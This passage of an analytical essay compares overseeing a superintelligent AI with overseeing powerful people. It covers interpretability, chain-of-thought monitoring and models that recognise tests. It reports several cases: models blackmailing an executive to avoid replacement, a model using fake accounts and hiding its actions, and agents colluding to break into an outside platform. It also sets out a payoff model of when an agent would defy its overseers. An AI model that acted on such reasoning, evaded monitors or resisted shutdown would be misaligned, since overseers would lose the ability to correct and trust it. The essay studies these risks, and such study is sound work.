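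The critic in *quick takes* also distinguishes knowing what people want, which any clever AI will manage, from caring about it. Pope thinks this misses the claim, which is that a network can easily build human values into its decisions, so an AI would acquire them before it could destroy civilisation. The critic's other worry is harder to answer. A theory of how an AI will behave once it can overpower people has to be right on its first real trial. Newton's mechanics passed two centuries of tests before failing at very high speeds, but physicists had the chance to correct it.

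Byrnes finds many of the optimistic arguments plausible for AI trained like today's language models, though he finds some of the pessimistic ones plausible too. His main objection is that the most powerful systems will probably be different, and will keep learning as they work, as people do. Tests on such a system start to go out of date as soon as it learns something new. A little learning rarely changes anyone's character, and testers could let copies learn for a while and then test them again. But Byrnes is thinking of years of learning in jobs that no tester foresaw, which would make the model more like a politician who has changed in office.

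### How much of a model people can read

Since that exchange, researchers have become much better at working out what happens inside models. A neural network is built from small units called neurons, each of which responds more or less strongly to a given input. For years most researchers thought that unrelated concepts shared the same neurons, which would make neurons nearly useless for understanding what a network is doing. The famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

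In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread such cases. The cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage of the essay. Other neurons start with a single idea and expand to related ones. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

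Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative responses are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons on its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the new percentages depend on what counts as "one job". But Anthropic researchers found something similar in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), where a neuron rarely contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

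Other researchers are much less impressed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be right, because knowing what a neuron responds to doesn't explain how thousands of them combine to produce a decision. Similarly, somebody who knows nine in ten of the words in a draft treaty may still miss that two clauses together let one side walk away. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one of the field's original hopes was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anybody had seen it. Overseers of a superintelligence would need that ability most, and a list of what neurons respond to doesn't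 yet provide it. Still, the 2026 work, which has no equivalent for a president's brain, should make us less confident that the inside of a powerful AI must stay opaque.

OpenAI has relied mainly on something easier to read, the chain of thought, which is the text in which modern models reason before answering. OpenAI rewards the outcome and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad idea there. The nearest human equivalent may be Nixon's secret White House tapes, which helped to end his presidency.

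In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that it is getting harder to oversee models by reading their written reasoning. Models now mix that reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. At least the last two problems are likely to get worse as models become more capable. Pachocki hopes to make up for some of this loss with monitors that also read the network's internal activity.

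Even an honest chain of thought can mislead. Pachocki warns that if developers train a model hard enough on difficult objectives, it can learn to bend its thoughts to fit the goal, even if its intentions are generally good. Some politicians similarly sincerely believe whatever suits them. Voters can draw on long experience of human self-deception when judging politicians, but Pachocki cautions against assuming that a machine will generalise from human principles in a human way.

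### Tests that the model recognises

If overseers cannot directly examine a model's aims, they can still put the model in a tempting situation and watch what it does. This works only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it does when it thinks the temptation is real.

Current models often notice when they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reviews Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the network reviewed each transcript of an automated behaviour test, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far the model had privately treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

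Suppose that a model recognises a share r of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves at a rate b whenever it thinks the situation is real. Testers will then observe:

observed rate of misbehaviour = (1 − r) × b

If r is 43% and b is 1%, testers see misbehaviour 0.57% of the time. That error is tolerable, and they could correct for it. The problem is worse if r depends on what is at stake. A staged chance to cheat on a spreadsheet looks like ordinary work, but a staged chance to seize a data centre looks like a test. If the model recognises nearly all such high-stakes tests, testers will see almost no misbehaviour in them, however large b is.

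The 43% figure doesn't show that this is happening. The model's choices in those transcripts might have been no better, or even worse, and cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect. The measurement does support the white-box side, because it detected the model's recognition whether or not the model mentioned it, which no interviewer can do with a job candidate.

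A 2026 dispute shows how hard it can be for overseers to understand why a model behaves as it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. Anthropic and AISI both had the transcripts, but they disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models noticed the test, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports.

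Models can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth, from January, was found only in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as serious.

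Anthropic had 481 million records of AI activity, more than any investigator has ever had of a general's working life. No person could read that many, so Anthropic needed an AI to do most of the reading. Overseers who rely on this method have to trust both the AI that acted and the AI that reads the records.

Human leaders also behave better when somebody is watching, and being a governor doesn't test how a person will handle nuclear codes. Voters still have some grounds for extrapolating from the lower office to the higher one, because they share a psychology with the candidate and have seen many earlier people make the same move. But nobody has yet seen an AI go from having no chance of overpowering humanity to having a good chance.

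### What METR could not rule out

Anthropic tries to combine this evidence in its risk reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions to be very low, though not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to low. The case rests partly on the claims that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities and are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour unnoticed. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

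In October, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

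The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, although it redacted nothing. Few voters would be reassured by an audit of their government done on those terms. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks better access would not be enough, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

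METR agreed because the AI's abilities were limited. This reason matters most for the comparison with powerful people, because limited ability is the one reassurance that a superintelligence would remove by definition. If overseers still can't rule out hidden aims by then, they will have to rely on safeguards that METR was unwilling to rely on in 2026.

### Checking an answer without understanding it

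Overseers do not always need to understand an agent to trust its work. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge first released their proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. At one line a second, eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days to look at every line, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release.

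They could do so because a fairly small checking program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to make sure that the statement at the top is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumes nothing improper, but that takes far less reading than checking the whole proof themselves. The prover's motives don't matter, because a Claude that wanted to deceive mathematicians would still have had to find a flaw in the checker or in their reading of the statement.

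People can come to understand a proof after it is released. Five days after this proof's release, a 76,000-line version appeared that a determined team could read. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that computer checks confirmed that version too.

A government would love to have such a checker for advice from a superintelligence. Parts of many decisions do allow one, but they are seldom the parts that people argue about:

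| Decision | What a check could settle beforehand | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing electoral districts | Whether the districts have equal populations | Whether the map is fair |
| Reforming pensions | Whether the sums add up under stated assumptions | Whether wages and birth rates will match the assumptions |
| Launching a nuclear weapon | Whether the order came from the president | Whether the attack is lawful or wise |
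| Signing a peace treaty | Whether its formal obligations conflict | Whether the other side will keep it |
| Training a more capable AI | Whether the training program ran as written | What the new system will want |

A proof has a precise standard of success that everybody accepts in advance. In politics, people disagree about the standard, and the result depends on how others react. A plan to deter an invasion may look sound until the invasion starts, and if no invasion comes, nobody can be sure that the plan was the reason. Pachocki notes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. An AI's spectacular record in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of good strategic advice than it seems, and no evidence that the advice is honest.

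Leaders already take advice from generals and central bankers that they can't check. They cope by asking other experts of similar ability, and a non-expert can sometimes judge which of two experts has the better argument. With a superintelligence, a government could also insist on plans in small steps, each with a result that people can measure before they approve the next. But the best plan may not divide into such steps, and a rival government that simply trusts its AI could move faster.

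## Why able subordinates obey, and whether a superintelligence would

Leaders take advice they can't check, partly because they expect their advisers to be loyal. A finance minister may understand the budget far better than the prime minister and still have no wish to replace her. If people could count on a superintelligence to be loyal in the same way, they would need to understand it much less.

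### LeCun's brilliant aide

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued for years that people could control superintelligent AI. Futurism quotes him asking why anyone should feel threatened by leading smarter machines, when political, business and military leaders already have staff who are often smarter than they are. He argues that most of those staff don't want the leader's job, and that developers will therefore build AI to resemble "the supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member" (quoted in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*). He expects this AI to work on an agenda set by people.

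The argument depends on separating intelligence from the wish to dominate, as LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador did in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). Intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but doesn't supply the goals. People tend to confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate because they descend from social primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain rank. Orangutans are also clever, but they live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. AI never went through natural selection, so it had no need to evolve a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people give it.

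LeCun would make an AI loyal by building its drives into its architecture. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI* describes his "objective-driven AI", a system that could act only to complete objectives people had given it, within built-in limits. The most important limits would be submission to humans and empathy, but the system would also need many simpler ones, such as not running people over.

LeCun is right that clever subordinates mostly obey and that the cleverest people seldom rule. But this shows only that intelligence doesn't produce ambition by itself. The claim that AI will lack ambition depends on developers being able to give it the drives they choose, and they can't yet confirm that they have.

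A leader with hundreds of aides can also survive a few disloyal ones, because the others may notice or refuse to help. Copies of a single AI model have all had the same training, so if one has a hidden wish to rule, the others probably have it too.

### Hinton's mother and baby

Hinton replies that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. At a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he compared a person supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, except that the gap could be much greater (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

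LeCun's presidents and advisers are counterexamples, though the difference in intelligence between them is small. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it can make a dog bite by acting directly on the dog's nervous system. This is closer to what developers do when they retrain a model than to what a president does with staff. So control doesn't always require the controller to be clever. But the virus acquired its method through a very long process of trial and error, and people might not get another try after an error that let a superintelligence escape.

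Hinton allows one exception to his rule, a baby controlling its mother. According to TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*, he says a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to it, and she genuinely cares about it. He wants developers to build AI that "cares more about us than it does about itself". According to TechCentral.ie, he prefers such an AI to LeCun's aide because "an assistant is someone you can fire" but "you can't fire your mother".

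Aguirre gave parents as one example of alignment without control. A baby can't dismiss its mother or change her aims, so Hinton's example accepts that people would lose most of their control and relies on alignment to keep them safe. Natural selection helped to produce maternal care because the babies of indifferent mothers often died, yet some mothers still neglect their children. Developers have no comparable record of success in making AI care for people.

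LeCun called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own. Both men want AI with built-in drives that make it treat people well, but they disagree about how hard this is and whether people would still be in charge afterwards. Shibu (2025), in *'We're Going to Be Their Boss'*, reports LeCun's view that people will relate to superintelligent AI as a boss does to staff. Hinton instead compares people to babies, who are not in charge.

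### What the two men said in autumn 2026

Neither man has changed his position much. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, interviewed LeCun, who now runs AMI Labs, about recent incidents in which AI agents exceeded their limits. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun said such agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test AI.

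In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction, the Korean news site iNews24 reported. He said that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge. He also expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, so he thinks no superhuman system can suddenly appear and rule.

The next day, the Guardian published an interview in which Hinton said "Now we're creating alien beings" and that he thought people had only a couple of years to adapt, according to Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*. Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. That day he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI that can hack. At the Toronto lecture, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings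 of their answers, went further and warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have prevented the July break-in, but the agents' reasons for breaking in are less comforting. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. They apparently had no wish to dominate anyone, which supports LeCun's view that ability doesn't bring ambition, but they still attacked another company because they thought it would help with their task.

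### When defiance pays

Economists who study principals and agents usually explain obedience by what the agent stands to gain or lose. A simple version needs four quantities:

- q is the chance that defiance succeeds.
- V is the value to the agent of successful defiance.
- L is the loss if defiance fails.
- W is the value of continuing to serve.

A calculating agent defies when:

qV − (1 − q)L > W

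As an illustration, suppose an ambitious presidential aide values seizing power at V = 100, would lose L = 50 if he tried and failed, and gets W = 10 from obeying. If he has a 5% chance of success, defiance is worth 5 − 47.5 = −42.5, less than the 10 he gets from obeying, so he obeys. If his chance is 90%, defiance is worth 90 − 5 = 85, so he rebels. He rebels once his chance of success, q, exceeds (W + L)/(V + L), which is 40% here.

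| Chance of success (q) | Value of defiance | What the aide does | Loss (L) needed to deter him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −42.5 | Obeys | None, since the job is worth more than the gamble |
| 40% | 10 | Could go either way | 50 |
| 50% | 25 | Defies | 80 |
| 90% | 85 | Defies | 800 |
| 99% | 98.5 | Defies | 8,900 |

The last column is (qV − W)/(1 − q), which grows without limit as q approaches 1 because punishment only follows failed defiance, and an agent that is almost sure of success has little reason to fear it. Overseers could make service more attractive instead, but at q = 90% they would have to raise W from 10 to 85, which is nearly as good as ruling.

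The remaining variable is V, the value the agent places on successful defiance. If V is below W, the value it places on continued service, the agent obeys even when q is 100%. In this model, alignment means having V below W. LeCun's aide and Hinton's mother both have a low V.

Most human aides probably have a low q, because few of them could seize power, and a low V, because many would hate the job. It is hard to tell which keeps them obedient, because at q = 5% the loyal aide and the schemer both obey. About half of open coup attempts succeed, and at those odds the aide in the example would rebel. Most officers never try, so they must expect worse odds or want power less than he does.

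The same uncertainty applies to AI and weakens the evidence from years of good behaviour. A model that can't successfully defy its developers has a reason to obey them whatever its aims are. A superintelligence could have a much higher q than any human aide, partly because it would plan better and partly because its copies might cooperate without recruiting strangers who could inform on them.

If progress is gradual, as LeCun predicts, and q rises slowly, some badly aligned systems will misjudge their chances, defy too early and get caught. People would then have a warning and time to respond. But this would mostly expose systems that are impatient or bad at estimating q, because better planners would wait.

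### What an AI could lose

A disloyal aide can lose his salary, his reputation, his freedom and, in some countries, his life. An AI model has no salary or family, but if it has aims, developers could still penalize it by stopping it from achieving them. They could retrain it to want something else, delete it, or cut off its access to computers and money. Because they could do this to every copy they control, the penalty could be harsher than any a court can impose on a person.

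The threat is weaker if the model expects to lose these things anyway. Companies often replace a model within months, however well it behaves. A model that cares about the more distant future may therefore expect to gain little from continued service and to lose little more by getting caught. Supporters of an ailing ruler face a similar calculation, because they gain less from loyalty when the ruler won't be there to reward it. If W and L both fall to zero, any chance of success makes defiance worthwhile.

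A model might also have no aims that outlast its current task. The inequality would then barely apply, because nothing would correspond to V. Such a model would obey out of habit formed in training, and it might disobey just as unreflectively in a situation unlike those it was trained on. This may describe some current models better than the scheming aide does, but it fits less well as developers build systems to pursue goals for weeks.

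### Why an agent without ambition might want power

The aide in the example has V = 100 because he wants to run the country. An AI with no such wish might still put a high value on defiance, because power is useful for almost any goal. This idea, called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final aims would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

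In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton gives the example of travelling from Switzerland to North America, which makes getting to an airport a subgoal. Gaining more power is a subgoal for an agent with almost any goal, and so is survival, as MIRI also argues. Hinton says AIs wouldn't need an instinct for this, because "it would be figured out by them". If he is right, it doesn't matter much that AI never went through natural selection.

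Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One follows if people switch an agent off, and the other nine are possible only if it stays on. If the agent's favourite outcome is equally likely to be any of the ten, there is a 90% chance that it would rather stay on, even if it doesn't value staying on for its own sake.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell put a similar case to LeCun in a 2019 debate. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is a small chance, p, that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot can prevent this by disabling the person without penalty. Doing so raises the probability of delivering the coffee from 1 − p to 1, so it is the best policy for getting coffee, however small p is.

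LeCun answered that nobody sensible would build such a robot without safeguards. In the toy case, a designer could add a penalty c, measured in coffees, for disabling people. The robot would then disable someone only if p were greater than c, so a large enough c would make it safe. This works if the designer has thought of the harm and the robot adopts the penalty. With modern AI, the second condition is harder to meet, because developers train a system until it behaves as if the penalty were there, which doesn't guarantee that the system has adopted it.

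A separate weakness of the count of nine agents in ten is that it doesn't give the probability that a trained model will seek power. The count can show that power is useful for most conceivable aims, but developers train an AI to be helpful rather than picking its aims at random, and most conceivable aims will never occur in a real model.

Resources can also be useful without being worth seizing. Most employees could use more money, but they don't steal it from their company. An AI that has to book one flight would gain almost nothing by taking over the airline. This objection is strong for small tasks with a clear end, but much weaker for an AI that has to make a company grow for ten years against determined competitors, because more money and computing power would keep helping it.

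Instrumental convergence therefore gives a reason to expect V to be above zero for many capable agents, and to rise as their tasks become longer and more open-ended. It doesn't show that V will exceed W. LeCun could still be right that developers will keep V low, but they would have to counteract this tendency, because the absence of a dominance instinct wouldn't by itself keep V low.

### Models as disloyal employees

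In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment that treated AI models as possible insider threats, the security term for employees who turn against their employer. The researchers placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where each could read and send emails without human approval.

In the best-known scenario, the model's goal was to promote American competitiveness. It read company emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon with a system that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

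The researchers then varied the pressures on the models. The threat of replacement was enough to produce blackmail even without a conflict of goals. A conflict of goals without any threat led some models to leak confidential plans to a rival company. With neither pressure, the models almost never misbehaved. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the misconduct but didn't end it.

The blackmail scenario comes close to the extreme case in which W and L are both near zero. A model that will be shut down by the evening has little to gain from further service and little left to lose. Anthropic also designed the scenario so that the model had few other ways to protect itself, and knew of no case in which a model had resorted to blackmail in real use. The rates are therefore very weak evidence of how often an ordinary AI assistant would act against its owner.

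In one version of the experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. Some people would call the blackmail role-play, since the internet is full of stories about machines that fight for survival, and Hinton himself thinks the behaviour came from internet text. But role-play doesn't obviously explain why the model would behave worse when it thinks the victim exists.

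In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in this test. So developers can train away a kind of disloyalty once they know about it. The result is weaker evidence that they can prevent kinds they haven't thought of, particularly as newer models often recognise when they are being tested.

The most worrying behaviour of 2026 came from tests that went wrong. In one hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts against a real developer. Field reports Christiano as saying that the model also hid what it had done and hacked the developer's email.

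Nobody had threatened to replace this model or given it a conflicting goal. It behaved like a salesman who forges a customer's signature to meet his quota. LeCun's proposal doesn't obviously rule out such behaviour, because an agent can submit to the goal it is given and still pursue it ruthlessly. His additional limits would have to cover the agent's methods too.

### How far the comparison with employees holds

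In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) examines which parts of the employment relationship carry over to AI. He combines the economics of principals and agents with agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. He imagines a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't specify which websites the agent may use, when it must ask permission, or whether it may hire anyone.

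An employer could never write down every such detail for a human agent either. The law fills the gaps with a duty of loyalty, which forbids an agent to take secret profits, help the other side in a deal, compete with the principal, or misuse confidential information. Kolt thinks translating this duty for AI is, on some level, the alignment problem itself. A court can judge an agent's conduct by this duty, but writing it down doesn't make the agent loyal.

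| Part of the relationship | Human employee | AI agent | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Often knows more about the work than the employer | Often knows more than the user | Yes |
| Discretion | Has to interpret incomplete instructions | Has the same problem | Yes |
| Loyalty | May put self-interest first | May serve its developer's interests over the user's, and shows some signs of pursuing its own | Partly |
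| Delegation | Usually needs the principal's consent to appoint others | Can create further AI agents or hire people | Yes, but the chain can grow much faster |
| Incentives | Responds to pay, promotion and penalties | May not respond to any of them | Doubtful |
| Monitoring | Works at a speed that a manager can follow | May act too fast, on too large a scale or in ways nobody expected | Poorly |
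| Enforcement | Can lose money, freedom and standing | Has no money or standing of its own to lose | Poorly |

The comparison is therefore more useful for describing the problem than for solving it. Kolt proposes making AI agents more visible to outsiders and holding the companies and people behind them liable. Liability would give those companies a reason to build loyal systems, which matters a great deal while the companies can still correct them. It would do less to restrain an AI that had already escaped their control, and a company can't pay damages after human extinction.

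The economist Robin Hanson argued that research on principals and agents gives no reason to expect cleverer agents to cause worse problems. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed that research in *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us About AI Risk?* (2020) and found that its models seldom include an agent far more capable than its principal and usually assume someone can enforce the contract. The research suggests that AI agents might gain something at their principals' expense, but it can't show whether they would gain a little or nearly everything.

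The assumption about contracts matters more than the one about intelligence. A company can employ a treasurer who understands its accounts far better than the directors do, and if he steals from it, a court can make him repay the money. The court doesn't have to be cleverer than the treasurer, because the police are stronger than he is. But nobody might be strong enough to enforce a judgment against a superintelligence.

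## What happens to oversight as the gap in ability widens

A judge who is bad at accounts can still rule on a dishonest treasurer's case, because an auditor explains what happened, the treasurer's lawyer disputes it, and the judge decides whom to believe. If the auditor went slowly enough, the judge could follow every step. A superintelligence might differ from the treasurer only in degree, in which case better auditors would be enough to oversee it. Or its reasoning might be so far beyond the judge's that no explanation would help.

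Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Nobody had to state this assumption, because every government so far has consisted of people. Citizens need to be able to follow a government's reasons to assess them, and to recognise an abuse of power to contest it.

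### Six tests of an authority

Rost draws six tests from political theory and AI safety research, tries each on an existing institution, and finally applies all six to an imaginary superintelligence with authority over one limited matter, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. People could override, suspend or dissolve this authority, and would have to renew its mandate periodically. Rost assumes the system is trying to do its job, so most of the problems in the table would remain even if developers had largely solved alignment.

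| Test | An existing institution | A superintelligent authority | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legitimacy:** citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use a program with a secret formula to predict reoffending, but only with warnings about its limits | Citizens couldn't follow its reasoning even if they could see all of it | Fails, and needs new theory |
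| **Accountability:** somebody can demand answers and impose penalties | Central banks publish minutes, testify to legislators and get new leaders through political appointment | Overseers couldn't judge its answers or be sure that penalties would work | Depends on technical progress |
| **Corrigibility:** people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators had a six-month limit, and Cincinnatus resigned after 16 days | It would have to accept limits that it could overcome | Depends on technical progress |
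| **Non-domination:** the governed can contest what it does | Member states, courts and the European Parliament can all check the European Commission | It could interfere in people's lives at will, however kindly it behaved | Fails, and needs new theory |
| **Subsidiarity:** it acts only where lower levels of government can't | In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed EU law, and the Commission withdrew it, citing a lack of support from governments | It would do nearly everything better, so its remit would tend to grow | Fails, but better design might help |
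| **Resilience:** the wider system can cope if it breaks down | After the 2008 financial crisis, governments added layers of supervision, though they changed less than they might have | Everyone would depend on a single system | Fails, but better design might help |

Central banks are the most useful comparison, because they already hold power over people who mostly don't understand what they do. Legislators cope with the help of staff economists, and they can see whether inflation is near its target. If the bank's published minutes are vague, they can question its governor, and if the answers are evasive, they can choose a different governor when the term ends.

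Rost finds that checks like these would stop being independent of one another. Suppose a central bank abuses its power, and each of three checks has a one in ten chance of missing the abuse. If the checks are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same legislators understanding the bank, and the bank has a one in ten chance of fooling them, the chance that all three fail is one in ten. A superintelligence might fool the legislators nine times in ten, and a fourth check that relied on the same people would hardly help.

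In Rost's analysis, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination share a weakness because each requires overseers who can evaluate the system for themselves. The courts, voters and colleagues who check a human ruler also share some weaknesses, since one well-kept secret can defeat all of them. But a president rarely understands every subject better than every judge, journalist and rival.

Rost's tests are open to the objection that they were rigged, because they come from democratic theory, which values public understanding, and Rost applied them to a system defined by thinking beyond public understanding. Rost replies that the tests don't condemn everything, since human institutions get mixed results. That is true, but it doesn't really answer the objection, because something incomprehensible will always fail a test of comprehension. The point about shared weakness is stronger because it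 doesn't depend on democratic values. A dictator who wants several independent checks on his secret police has the same problem if none of his inspectors can understand what the police are doing.

The verdict on legitimacy also depends on why people can't follow the system's reasoning. It might be opaque, meaning that researchers lack the tools to read it, or incomprehensible, meaning that people couldn't follow it even with perfect tools. Rost accepts that if the reasoning is only opaque, the problem is technical and researchers may solve it. He thinks the reasoning is more likely to be incomprehensible, because a system limited to reasoning that people can follow would lose much of its advantage.

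People could instead trust a superintelligence on its record, as patients trust surgeons, but they would need a reliable record. A system that understood the economy much better than its overseers could influence the statistics they used to judge it, and they would struggle to work out what would have happened without it. Economists already argue with central banks about the effects of their policies, but both sides have similar expertise and much the same data.

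Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system for themselves, but doesn't say how wide a gap is too wide. The difference in ability between a minister and a superintelligence could therefore be only one of degree and still put overseers in a different kind of situation, if they can evaluate the minister for themselves but not the superintelligence.

### A chief executive at one-fiftieth speed

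A gap in ability can be in speed, quality or both. A faster mind has the thoughts a person would have, but sooner, while a better mind has thoughts a person couldn't have at all. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, illustrates a gap in quality with an ant, which couldn't play chess however long it had to think.

Aguirre's analogy of the slow chief executive is mainly about speed. She runs a company but lives at one-fiftieth the pace of her human employees. In Clark's (2025) retelling in *Import AI 435*, several working weeks pass at the company whenever she sleeps. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten 40-hour weeks. During one of her own working weeks, it gets through 2,000 hours, about a year's work for every employee.

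Suppose her managers bring her 20 decisions a week, and she needs 15 minutes for each. At normal speed that takes five hours. At one-fiftieth speed, 1,000 decisions arrive during one of her working weeks, which would take her 250 hours. If she does nothing else, she gets through 160 in 40 hours, and each of those holds up the company for twelve and a half hours.

She can lose control even if her staff are loyal. They want the company to do well, which it can't if it waits for her, so they find respectable ways to settle things without her. After a year of their time, she still has the title and the power to overrule anyone, but most of the decisions she could overrule have already been carried out.

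The arithmetic is right, but slow overseers are common. A company's board may meet eight times a year, and voters choose a government every four or five years. They keep some control by deciding a few large matters, such as who is in charge and how much money is available. The chief executive could do the same by keeping the 160 most important decisions for herself. But somebody has to pick those 160, and that person gains the agenda control that Boudreaux warns about.

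A company can't freeze its staff between meetings, but operators can pause an AI system while they read its work. If the system does 50 hours of work in one hour and a person needs five hours to check it, the whole job takes six hours. That is still about eight times human speed, but a rival who skips the check works at fifty times human speed. Overseers can therefore deal with a gap in speed if they are willing to wait and can get their competitors to wait too.

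Waiting helps much less with a gap in quality. In another version of Aguirre's fern comparison, the fern has built a completely loyal AI and left it detailed notes, and the AI can ask the fern one question a week. The AI would still have to make most judgements itself, and giving the fern longer to think about each question wouldn't change that.

### Help from trusted AI

People will be able to use AI to help them oversee a superintelligence. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that the relevant contest is between AI and people assisted by AI. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and doubt that the first would have an overwhelming advantage.

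Barak and Edelman's argument depends on the difference between short-term and long-term work. Other people can judge an engineer's bridge design as it stands, but nobody can judge a leader's strategy with confidence until it has played out over years. Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at short-term work like the engineer's. They think extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in strategy because the world is chaotic, and that beyond some point even a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

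In Swedish men's army entrance examinations, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, mayors 0.6, and doctors 1.2. Societies evidently don't choose their cleverest people as leaders. But all these groups are within one standard deviation of each other, so the figures are weak evidence about an agent far outside the human range. An AI seeking power would also only have to plan somewhat better than its opponents month by month, which doesn't require predicting the economy ten years ahead.

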